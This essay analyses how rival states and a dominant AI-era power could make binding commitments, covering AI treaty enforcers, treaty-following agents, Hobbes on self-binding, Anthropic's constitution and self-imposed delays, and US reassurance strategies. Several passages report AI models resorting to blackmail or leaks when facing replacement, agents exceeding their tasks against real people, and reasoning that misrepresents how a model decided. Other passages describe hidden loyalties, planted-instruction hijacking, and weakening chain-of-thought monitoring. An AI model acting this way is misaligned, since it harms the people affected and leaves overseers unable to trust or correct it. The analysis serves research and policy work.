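Both sides could watch the construction of a joint enforcer, such as the impartial US-Chinese military that Forethought imagines. Many people would have a strong incentive to capture a human force of this kind, because anyone who won over its generals could rule everyone. Forethought thinks putting AI in control might remove this problem, since the two countries would design the AI systems' motives together and could in principle make them easy to check and impossible to tamper with. But engineers from either country might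 train a hidden loyalty into the systems, and the country that hosted the computers could send in troops to seize them. Anyone who controlled the information that reached the enforcer could also fool it.

The countries also have to decide who can switch the system off. If each country has its own off switch, either can cancel the deal at any time. If the switch works only when both countries use it, they can still change the deal together, but if a malfunction hurts one country and benefits the other, the country that benefits may refuse to switch the system off. Without a switch, both countries are stuck with the system they built, even if it malfunctions.

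Forethought also suggests that rivals could merge some of the functions they now duplicate. The early members of the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, partly to make war among themselves less likely. If the United States and China relied on a single chain of chip factories, with half the steps in each country, neither could attack the other without crippling its own chip supply. This arrangement would not depend on a central machine that one side might fool. But each country could seize the factories on its own territory or stop supplying its partner, and advanced AI might help it replace the rest quickly. Leaving a merged system would hurt the country that left, but it may accept the harm, as Britain did when it left the European Union in 2020.

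Forethought reports a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI itself together. If there is only one project, nobody has to fear losing to another. The obvious danger is that either partner could steal a copy of the system and continue to train it in secret, or that the country with the data centres could expel the other's staff and keep the machines. A partner that could shut the project down alone might threaten to do so to win unrelated disputes. Joint development also doesn't prevent separate secret projects, so the partners would still have to look for hidden computers.

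*Treaty-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes that each government keep its own AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents would follow the government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. The idea grew out of "law-following AI", a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law.

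Suppose a minister tells an agent to plan a cyberattack on another country's power grid. The agent first writes out its reasoning. It looks for treaty clauses that might forbid the attack and considers their plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it may look up the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates the probability that the attack would breach the treaty. If that probability is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and perhaps suggests a lawful alternative.

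Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without such agents, even honest governments will find it harder to make believable promises. An agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty because it calculated that the government would benefit, and other countries would probably assume the government had ordered it. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to newspapers, and they worry about prosecution. AI agents might do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

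They also hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have blocked arms control deals before because inspectors may learn military secrets. This seems optimistic. Each country still has to know that the other trained its agents as agreed and is still using them. A government could give forbidden tasks to a department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover, or lie to its own agents about what an operation was for. Outsiders could hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. And a government can always switch its agents off and have people do the job, so the treaty binds it only as far as it depends on AI. That may not be far at first, but a country whose army and civil service ran mostly on such agents would find it very hard to act without them.

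### Commitments between AI systems

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a world in which the rivals are AI systems and no authority stands above them. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that such systems could read each other's code. Systems with short, precise goals might even merge those goals into one. But modern AI systems are trained on huge amounts of data, and the results are messy and opaque. Two systems with different training might understand each other less well than two people do. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could be bad at commitment at first and improve later if they redesign themselves to be easier to read. Even then, a system could secretly arrange something in the outside world before letting anyone inspect it.

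AI systems that couldn't read each other's intentions might pay for an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that would judge whether promises were sincere but wouldn't punish anyone. They could build it together to prevent any of them from biasing it. The arbitrator might need to be enormously more capable than the systems it judged, since humans have about 86 billion neurons and still can't explain most of what goes on in a worm with 302. If running the arbitrator cost more than the deals were worth, nobody would pay for it.

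A possibility that takes fewer resources is a network of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together, then A and C can make deals through B. This works only where such links exist.

Simple automatic devices don't require anyone to understand a complicated mind. Leskelä's example is a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The self-punishing enforcers that Forethought describes belong partly in this category, but a device simple enough for everyone to understand can't express a complicated treaty, and a clever builder may have left itself a way out. Game theorists have also studied delegation, in which one party sends an agent with different goals to act for it. For example, a company's owners might appoint a manager to keep the company in the market regardless of profits, so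 that competitors won't expect threats to drive it out. Treaty-following agents are roughly this kind of delegate. Delegation helps only if others can check the delegate's goals, which may be as hard to check as those of the party that sent it.

Reputation is the most familiar mechanism, but it may fail when the stakes are highest. A patient AI system could keep every promise for years while the stakes were low, then cheat once it could eliminate its partners. Leskelä is somewhat more hopeful that verification will favor promises over threats, since it usually takes work from both sides and nobody wants to help confirm that a threat against them is real. The exception is simple automatic devices, which suit threats well.

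A little experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can use commitments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which they bargained with each other while trying to reach a goal. A player who helps another tends to lose something at first and benefit only later, so the other is tempted to take the help and return nothing. Some contracts were written in computer code and others in ordinary language that someone had to interpret. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. But the game had a built-in way to enforce contracts, which great powers lack.

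### How well current systems keep to a text

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether AI systems follow written principles and mostly discouraging on whether outsiders can confirm it.

Companies already train their models to follow written rules, and the rules have become harder to get around. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took minutes to discover a general way past the safety rules of a model from one generation and several hours for a model from the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. But every system the institute tested still had some weakness, and a treaty enforcer would have to withstand the best hackers of several governments for as long as the treaty lasted.

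Systems also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests in which leading models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its work by October. A joint enforcer that went beyond its task in a similar way would have weapons and might be very hard to pause.

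Enforcing a treaty also means interpreting it. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in a major international law competition in 2025, the briefs earned average to superior scores, and sometimes nearly perfect ones, although judges thought the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation. Maas and Olasunkanmi also report a more worrying finding by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and regard as legally required. The models correctly described how a lawyer should identify such rules and gave plausible answers. But when Deeks and Hollis pressed them, the models turned out to have done a general literature search and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

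If a treaty-following agent did the same, its written reasoning might look flawless and have little to do with how it decided. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes the related criticism that the proposal assumes an AI system can reflect on whether an action is legal and then decide to refuse. Newer models are probably better at law, but a better legal argument doesn't necessarily describe more accurately how the model reached its conclusion.

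For a while, written reasoning looked like the best way to check a model's intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intended to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that such monitoring might not remain possible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that would make this monitoring less useful. One is solving problems without writing out reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning looks like, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

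AISI's own tests suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something wrong. It reported in December that many of these were weakening in the newest models, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. AISI also works under fairly cooperative conditions, because developers generally want the tests to find problems. A treaty inspector would be examining a rival's military system, which the rival might have designed to mislead inspectors.

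This evidence comes mostly from general-purpose models whose developers compete to make them as capable as they can, so it doesn't show that AI enforcement is impossible. Two governments could build a weaker enforcer and put most of their effort into making it easy to understand. They could also examine its internal computations rather than rely on its written reasoning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope this approach will succeed, and they expect AI systems to do much of the work of decoding other AI systems. But they have in mind an institution that can choose its AI systems for their transparency and spend heavily on analysing them. A weak enforcer between two rivals would have to resist attacks by the strongest AI systems on both sides.

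A dominant power could govern by ordinary means for decades while it waited for better tools and tested its enforcer thoroughly, then entrust the constitution to the enforcer only when it was satisfied. But if rivals wait until they can fully trust the enforcer, one of them may win first and no longer want a deal.

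## Whether a power with no superior can bind itself

A dominant power that entrusts its constitution to an AI system has bound itself only if it can't take the constitution back. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument that a supreme ruler can always take it back.

### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, considers whether a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly with supreme authority in a state, has to obey its own laws. He argues in chapter 26 that it doesn't:

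1. Only the sovereign can make laws, because the state can act only through the sovereign.
2. Only the sovereign can repeal laws, because repealing a law takes another law.
3. The sovereign can therefore free itself from any law that troubles it, whenever it likes.
4. Anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
5. So the sovereign is not subject to its own laws.

Hobbes also argues more generally that whoever can bind can release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound.

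Suppose a country with no remaining rivals passes a law against sending its robot army abroad. Ten years later its government wants to invade a neighbour, so it repeals the law and invades the same day. Hobbes would say that the government had been free to invade even while the law was in force.

The word "only" in "bound only to himself" matters, because if the country had promised its neighbour not to invade, the neighbour would be the one entitled to release it from the promise. The French jurist Jean Bodin, writing 75 years before *Leviathan*, said that a king cannot be subject to his own laws but is bound by his contracts, because the other party has to consent to any change. Hobbes objects to promises of this sort for a different reason, that words with no force behind them protect nobody. So a dominant power has trouble binding itself either way, because nobody else has a say in whether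 it repeals its own laws and nobody can enforce the promises it makes to others.

### Replies from moral philosophy

Philosophers still argue about whether anyone can bind himself, mostly with individuals in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* credits the modern version of the argument to Marcus Singer, who argued in the late 1950s that nobody can owe himself anything. A creditor can waive a debt, so if Ann owed herself $5, she could waive it as soon as paying became inconvenient, and it is hard to see how she would owe anything.

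G. A. Cohen rejected the fourth step of Hobbes's argument. He thought that the power to repeal a law doesn't by itself free a lawmaker from it. If the law applies to everyone, he has to obey it until he repeals it. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, defends promises to oneself on similar grounds. If Ann makes Bob a promise, he can release her at any moment, but she has to keep it until he does. Rosati thinks the same holds when Ann makes the promise to herself.

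Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, also argues that people can release themselves from duties. But he believes that choosing to do what a duty to oneself forbids usually waives the duty, so it disappears just as someone is about to break it. The philosopher Paul Schofield sees no reason to call something that disappears in this way a duty.

How well the law restrains a government depends largely on how hard it is to repeal. If the government can repeal it and invade on the same day, Cohen may be right that the law applied until it was repealed, but that does not help the neighbour. If repeal takes three months of public debate, the neighbour can prepare, citizens can protest, and officers can decide what they will do if ordered to invade. Hobbes's fourth step is therefore convincing only when a power can free itself quickly and easily.

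Some philosophers argue that people can't always release themselves from duties to themselves just by deciding to. Kanygina gives the example of a diabetic who craves cake and tells herself that a slice or two won't hurt. She hasn't validly released herself from her duty to look after her health, because she is being weak-willed and careless. A state could apply this idea by requiring a waiting period before any repeal. That might stop a panicked cabinet, but not a ruler who had been planning an invasion for years.

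Schofield does believe in duties to one's future self, which the present self can't waive because it doesn't yet have the future self's point of view. Such duties are easier to accept for a state, since its future citizens are different people. Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist nobleman in Russia who prevents his older self from giving money to conservative causes. Schofield thinks people owe it to themselves not to restrict their later choices in this way. Founders of a dominant power who agreed with him would have a reason to leave their successors free to choose, rather than try to fix the future.

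All of these replies are about what someone ought to do. They might persuade some rulers, but they give the neighbour little protection against one without a conscience.

### Legislatures and their successors

Hobbes assumes that a sovereign keeps all of its powers whatever it does with them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned this in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he distinguished two senses in which a legislature might be all-powerful. A legislature with *continuing* sovereignty can make any law at any time, except one that limits later legislatures. A legislature with *self-embracing* sovereignty can also permanently give up some of its own power. Hart compared this to the old puzzle of whether an all-powerful God could give up being all-powerful. Both ideas are consistent, so logic alone can't settle which kind of sovereign a country has.

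Lawyers usually treat the British Parliament as a continuing sovereign. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, describes it as free to enact any law except one that binds its successors. Hart thought this rule held only because British judges and officials accept it. If they came to accept that Parliament could permanently give up a power, it could do so.

Even a continuing sovereign can restrain itself to some extent. In the European Communities Act 1972, Parliament instructed judges to give European law priority over British law, so in the early 1990s they refused to apply part of a later British statute on merchant shipping. Parliament could have repealed the Act at any time with an ordinary vote, but it kept the Act in force until Britain left the European Union in 2020. For almost half a century, the Act stopped Parliament from overriding European law by accident or a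 little at a time.

Hart's point applies to a dominant power because even an absolute ruler needs other people to carry out orders. A government can't repeal a law if all of the country's judges, soldiers and civil servants would refuse to recognise the repeal, even if the government is legally supreme. If AI systems do these people's jobs, whoever trains the systems decides what they will accept as a valid order. Engineers could train every system to ignore certain repeals, which would make self-embracing sovereignty much easier to achieve, but they could also retrain the systems later to accept those repeals.

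### Four ways to bind oneself

In *Passions and Constraint* (1995), the political theorist Stephen Holmes draws on Bodin to argue that limits can make a ruler more powerful. For example, a king who leaves punishment to independent judges avoids the hatred of the people they sentence, and a government that can't easily default on its debts can borrow more cheaply. This explains why a ruler might want to be bound, but not how to do it. The government still needs something to stop it from defaulting when the debt comes due.

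Thomas Schelling and Jon Elster described ways of removing an option instead of promising not to use it. Schelling's examples include an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it can't retreat. Elster's best-known example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He plugged his sailors' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. A dominant power has four broadly similar ways to limit its own options.

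A dominant power could *destroy the option* of attacking its neighbours, perhaps by dismantling the weapons that threaten them. Hobbes's argument doesn't apply here, because the government can't bring the weapons back just by changing its mind. The neighbours' safety depends on how long it would take to rebuild them. If rebuilding takes five years and the neighbours can prepare their defences in two, they are fairly safe. But a dominant power with automated factories might need only two months, and it would probably still have the designs. Destruction works best for things that nobody can recover, such as the secrecy of information a government has published.

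A power with no superior could *divide authority* so that no single body can undo the arrangement. Amending the US Constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Hobbes's argument still applies to these bodies acting together, since together they can release themselves, but not to any one of them. Suppose three bodies must agree before a government can repeal a rule, and each has a 20% chance of wanting to repeal it in a given decade. The chance that all three want to is less than 1% if they decide independently, but 20% if one party controls them all.

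Kant gave a similar answer for individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he thought one part of the mind binds another in a duty to oneself. The idea is more convincing for states, where a court and a legislature are different groups of people. Hobbes, however, thought that divided sovereignty led to civil war. The division may also mean little if one of the bodies commands the whole army.

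A dominant power could appoint an agent that will refuse its later orders, as Ulysses did when he told his sailors to keep him tied up even if he begged to be released. Hobbes's argument still applies if the ruler can replace the agent or change the agent's mind while the refusal still matters. Ulysses could not replace his crew, and they had to refuse him only until the ship passed the island, whereas a dominant power might need its agents to keep refusing for centuries.

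Finally, it could *change its own preferences*. For example, its rulers might raise their successors to find conquest disgusting. These successors would still be free to invade, as Hobbes could fairly say, but they would lose more than they gained by doing it, and that is enough to make a commitment binding. However, outsiders can't easily check whether the change is real, and later generations may revert.

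Elster himself came to doubt that Ulysses is a good model for constitutions, because the people who write them often want to bind others.

### A model trained to refuse its own developer

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has tried to build an agent that will refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Its *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the document's instruction that Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Anthropic says this applies even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

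If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, it makes sense to want them to be able to refuse orders, as people in those jobs can. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, and a general has no comparable way to change a soldier's conscience.

The constitution doesn't require Claude to prevent this. It gives the highest priority to what Anthropic calls safety, which includes not undermining the company's legitimate decisions to shut Claude down or replace it. So although Claude should refuse to help with a coup, it shouldn't resist when the company legitimately trains a new model.

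Anthropic has a good reason to want this, because a model that fought off retraining would preserve any mistakes in its values along with the clause about power, and nobody yet knows how to train a model without mistakes. The word "legitimate" allows some exceptions, since a conspirator who secretly retrained Claude would not be acting legitimately. But Claude would have to recognise what was happening, and the conspirator would control much of what Claude saw.

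A conspirator might not need to retrain Claude. The constitution covers mainline models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also change the text. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the company hasn't explained who is in charge of amendments or who has to approve them, though the paper also considers it far too early to make amendments difficult. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for shaping the model, not a source of legal liability. An article for Lawfare argues more broadly that the real power belongs to the corporation that builds and configures the model.

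Claude's refusal could still matter if it lasted long enough. A plot that needs Claude's help immediately will fail if Claude refuses, provided the plotters don't have another capable model. Retraining takes time and skilled staff, some of whom might object or go to the press. That protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a handful of people may then be able to retrain a model without anyone else noticing.

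To make the agent's refusal last longer, Anthropic would have to give someone else a say over changes. Suppose the computers that run Claude accepted a new version only if Anthropic, a court and an outside auditor had all approved it. With authority divided this way, Anthropic could no longer remove the clause alone, though the three could still remove it together.

Outside observers offer a weaker safeguard. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has given evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio access to its models similar to that of employees. They might notice a version of Claude trained without the clause and warn others, but access alone wouldn't let them stop it. A government with no superior would be even harder to restrain, because it could dismiss the evaluators, the auditor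 and the judges unless it had already given them some means of resisting.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic imposed two delays on itself. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

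In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's actions as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. He writes that the company might extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The 14-day wait could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

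Anthropic could also shorten the wait or abandon it, and it has adopted the rule only "as an experiment". On Hobbes's view, it is already free of the rule, but on Cohen's, it has to follow the rule until it changes it. The difference has some practical importance here, because employees could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it secretly used a new model for this research on the tenth day, but only of changing its mind if it first announced that the experiment was over. Either might hurt the company, because many of its recruits joined for its responsible practices, according to Amodei.

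Breaking a commitment would hurt a dominant power only if people found out. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's passage about the six-week pause on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader suspected that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would be spending the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, a fake pause would probably lead somebody to blow the whistle.

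The delays are also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland expects that keeping to the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. Even if six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days.

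Longer delays would improve safety more but would also be more tempting to abandon. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of such companies warned that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei wants a law imposing a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

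If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer release itself from the rule. Anthropic can ask for the law because it has a government above it. A state that nobody could stop or punish would have no one to ask, so to bind itself it would have to give the power of repeal to people or machines that it couldn't overrule.

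## Reassuring rivals before the lead is decisive

A dominant power may have nobody to fear, but for months or years before a state becomes dominant, its rivals can still attack it. They may have most reason to do so just before they lose the ability. The leading state might prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its future power, but only if its rivals believe the promise. It therefore has a selfish reason to make the promise hard to break.

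Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise. They use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive advantage in AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean deciding not to trample anyone, even when able to. Private companies build American AI, but Patell and Guest focus on promises by the government, partly because foreign governments may see little difference between the two. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state.

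Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first, which they call the *power shift problem*, is that the gains from trampling may far exceed any penalty. Losing $100 billion would hurt the United States today, but it might matter little if AI had made the country's economy many times larger. This is a version of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that a country's intentions may change after it gains power. A rival might trust the current president completely and still fear the next one, or fear what the current one will want after becoming the most powerful person in history.

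### Why an aggressive leader can imitate a restrained one

Patell and Guest set out the problem as a game between a leading country and its rival:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating the rival.
2. The leader sends a signal of restraint, which may cost it something.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack hurts both countries and ends the game.
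4. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each country would lose 10 in a war. If the leader dominated the rival, the rival would lose 50 and an aggressive leader would gain 100. If the leader gains its advantage and leaves the rival alone, neither country gains or loses anything.

The leader might try to prove its good intentions by paying a *sunk cost*, which it can't recover whatever it does later, such as a huge gift to a global health fund. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 for this, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to win 100. Any gift too expensive for the aggressive leader is also too expensive for the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader pay. Spreading the payments over many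 years makes no difference if the leader has to make them regardless of how it behaves.

A penalty that applies only if the leader exploits its advantage is more useful. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader will accept it, wait, and then dominate the rival for a net gain of 40. If the penalty is 100 or more, the leader gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so both kinds of leader keep the promise. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faces.

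A penalty would reveal an aggressive leader in one case, when the leader is so worried about the rival catching up later that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With the costs above, such a leader would refuse any penalty of 110 or more. The rival would respond to the refusal by attacking, so revealing the leader's aggression this way would do little to secure peace.

A bad reputation would probably not be a large enough penalty for breaking a promise, because it hardly matters to a state that is about to become unbeatable. Patell and Guest add that American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Some penalty might remain, since American leaders might prefer being admired in a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but an aggressive leader would probably not care much about that.

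Patell and Guest also show that a promise can lose its credibility if a restrained leader might later turn aggressive. A penalty of 100 would still deter such a leader if domination was worth no more than 100 to it. The change is dangerous when the penalty is smaller than the value an aggressive leader places on domination, or when new rulers want domination more than anyone expected. A penalty of 100 would not stop rulers who valued domination at 300.

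### How much reassurance is enough

The rival doesn't need to be certain that the leader will behave well in order to hold back. In the model, the rival loses 10 if it attacks, and 50 if it holds back and the leader turns out to be aggressive and dominates it. Holding back is therefore at least as good as attacking if the rival puts the chance of that outcome at 20% or less. In general, the threshold is the loss from attacking divided by the loss from domination. The numbers here are invented and don't predict what any real government would do.

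Real governments might also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, as Fearon does, or that the United States will be the one to get it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if it is, and an 80% chance that the United States would then trample China. Multiplying these gives a 29% chance that China is trampled, so they attack. If reassurance lowers the 80% to 50%, the total falls to 18% and they hold back, even though they still think a victorious United States would be as likely as not to trample them. But if they were sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage, reassurance would have to lower the 80% to 20%.

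This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could work under realistic uncertainty. And a rival that expects to catch up in ten years only needs to trust the promise for ten years.

The chance of domination at which a rival would attack depends heavily on how much it would lose by attacking. If an attack would lead to a nuclear war, with a loss of 40 to the rival, the rival would hold back even if it saw an 80% chance of domination. If the rival could secretly sabotage the leader's data centres at a loss of 1, it would do so at any chance above 2%. Reassurance that is enough to prevent a war might therefore fail to prevent sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly expects major wars to be the easiest attacks to deter, because the losses would so obviously be large, and warns that small attacks can grow into large ones.

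Protecting the data centres would also help. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the leader, the threshold in the original example would double from 20% to 40%. But Mueller points out that a country can't both protect itself as well as possible and stay vulnerable to reassure others. Making American AI vulnerable on purpose would also be difficult, since it is spread across many facilities owned by private companies.

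Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its power. The American government has not followed this advice very closely, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. Mueller thinks that foreign governments usually believe actions over words when the two conflict, and that they notice whatever confirms their existing suspicions. If a government races as hard as it can while promising to be gentle afterwards, the promise may not affect what its rivals believe.

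China may need less reassurance than American strategists assume. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that it is determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies go first and then copy their work and apply it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory.

### Measures that need no new technology

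Patell and Guest propose that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents, such as Claude's constitution, in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. An American system would then refuse to help a military planner overthrow a foreign government. If every American system always refused, the United States would have given up much of its ability to violate other countries' sovereignty.

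Nobody can yet train a system to refuse that reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply, so foreign inspectors couldn't rely on a single check. A system that refuses to plan an invasion might still help a physicist with research that leads to a new weapon. To prevent this, developers would have to make it refuse to help with much useful science. Special hardware might one day stop systems from acquiring the most threatening abilities, but it could take several years to develop and would not stop them from helping with ordinary research that leads to weapons.

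Congress could also make it harder for a president to order a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution lets a president report to Congress up to 48 hours after an attack begins and continue for up to 60 days, but an attack with advanced AI might be over in an afternoon. New laws could also fail to cover such an attack. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which would have excluded a one-day attack by machines.

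Covert operations are another gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before one begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight leading members, or give notice afterwards and explain the delay. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions. That would force a president who wanted to trample another country to involve more people, some of whom might object. It would not protect the rival if Congress also wanted to trample it.

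The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes. But officials leave, and a new rule about weapons designed by AI might convince rivals that such weapons are about to appear. Private diplomatic assurances are easy to give, even insincerely, so they prove little. Regular talks are more useful for noticing when the other side's intentions or fears are changing.

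### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

The more ambitious proposals try to create a penalty large enough to matter, or to remove the option of a first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

One is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the third party held money and returned it after ten years, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely as long as it keeps its promise. If it broke the promise, the host country could destroy the chips.

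The chips would have to be worth as much to the United States as domination, which would be hard to achieve with any number of chips. The United States might also use its new military power to seize them. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. But if enough chips remained at home to win the war and build replacements, losing the rest might not be much of a punishment.

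*Active shields*, which Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up most of the country's arsenal, since otherwise it could attack with its other weapons. They would also have to detect attacks reliably, even though the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

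A simpler version is a missile that disables itself over a particular country's territory. It only has to track its location, which is easier than determining who started a war. But a missile that disables itself over China can't be used to retaliate against China either, so the United States would lose some of its deterrent along with its ability to strike first.

*Automatic degradation* would use a self-punishing device like the one Forethought describes. If the device detected an American first strike, it might cut the power to America's own military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, any party could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to accept the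 result. Iran was much weaker than the countries that imposed the sanctions, whereas here the strongest country would have to accept automatic punishment. As with Forethought's device, an enemy could fool the system and the government could disable it.

All these measures have to survive when one generation of AI replaces another. If AI systems design their own successors, each would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. If the guarantee has a 95% chance of surviving each replacement, the chance that it is still in force after ten generations is only about 60%. At 99% per replacement, it is about 90%. During an intelligence explosion, ten generations might not take very long.

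A guarantee that nobody could remove would also prevent engineers from correcting mistakes, and a technique that could make respect for sovereignty permanent could do the same for a bad or malicious principle. A promise that a government made in 2030 to avoid a war might still restrict people in 2130, long after the rivalry had ended.

Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might be enough. As with divided authority, this is plausible only if no single president could undo them all. One risk is that rivals who learn that the United States can bind itself will press it for commitments unrelated to their survival.

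### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A recent dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how the American government responds to limits on its use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions and permit every lawful use, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

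In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave it three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions, and threatened to blacklist it or use emergency powers to compel it if it refused. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

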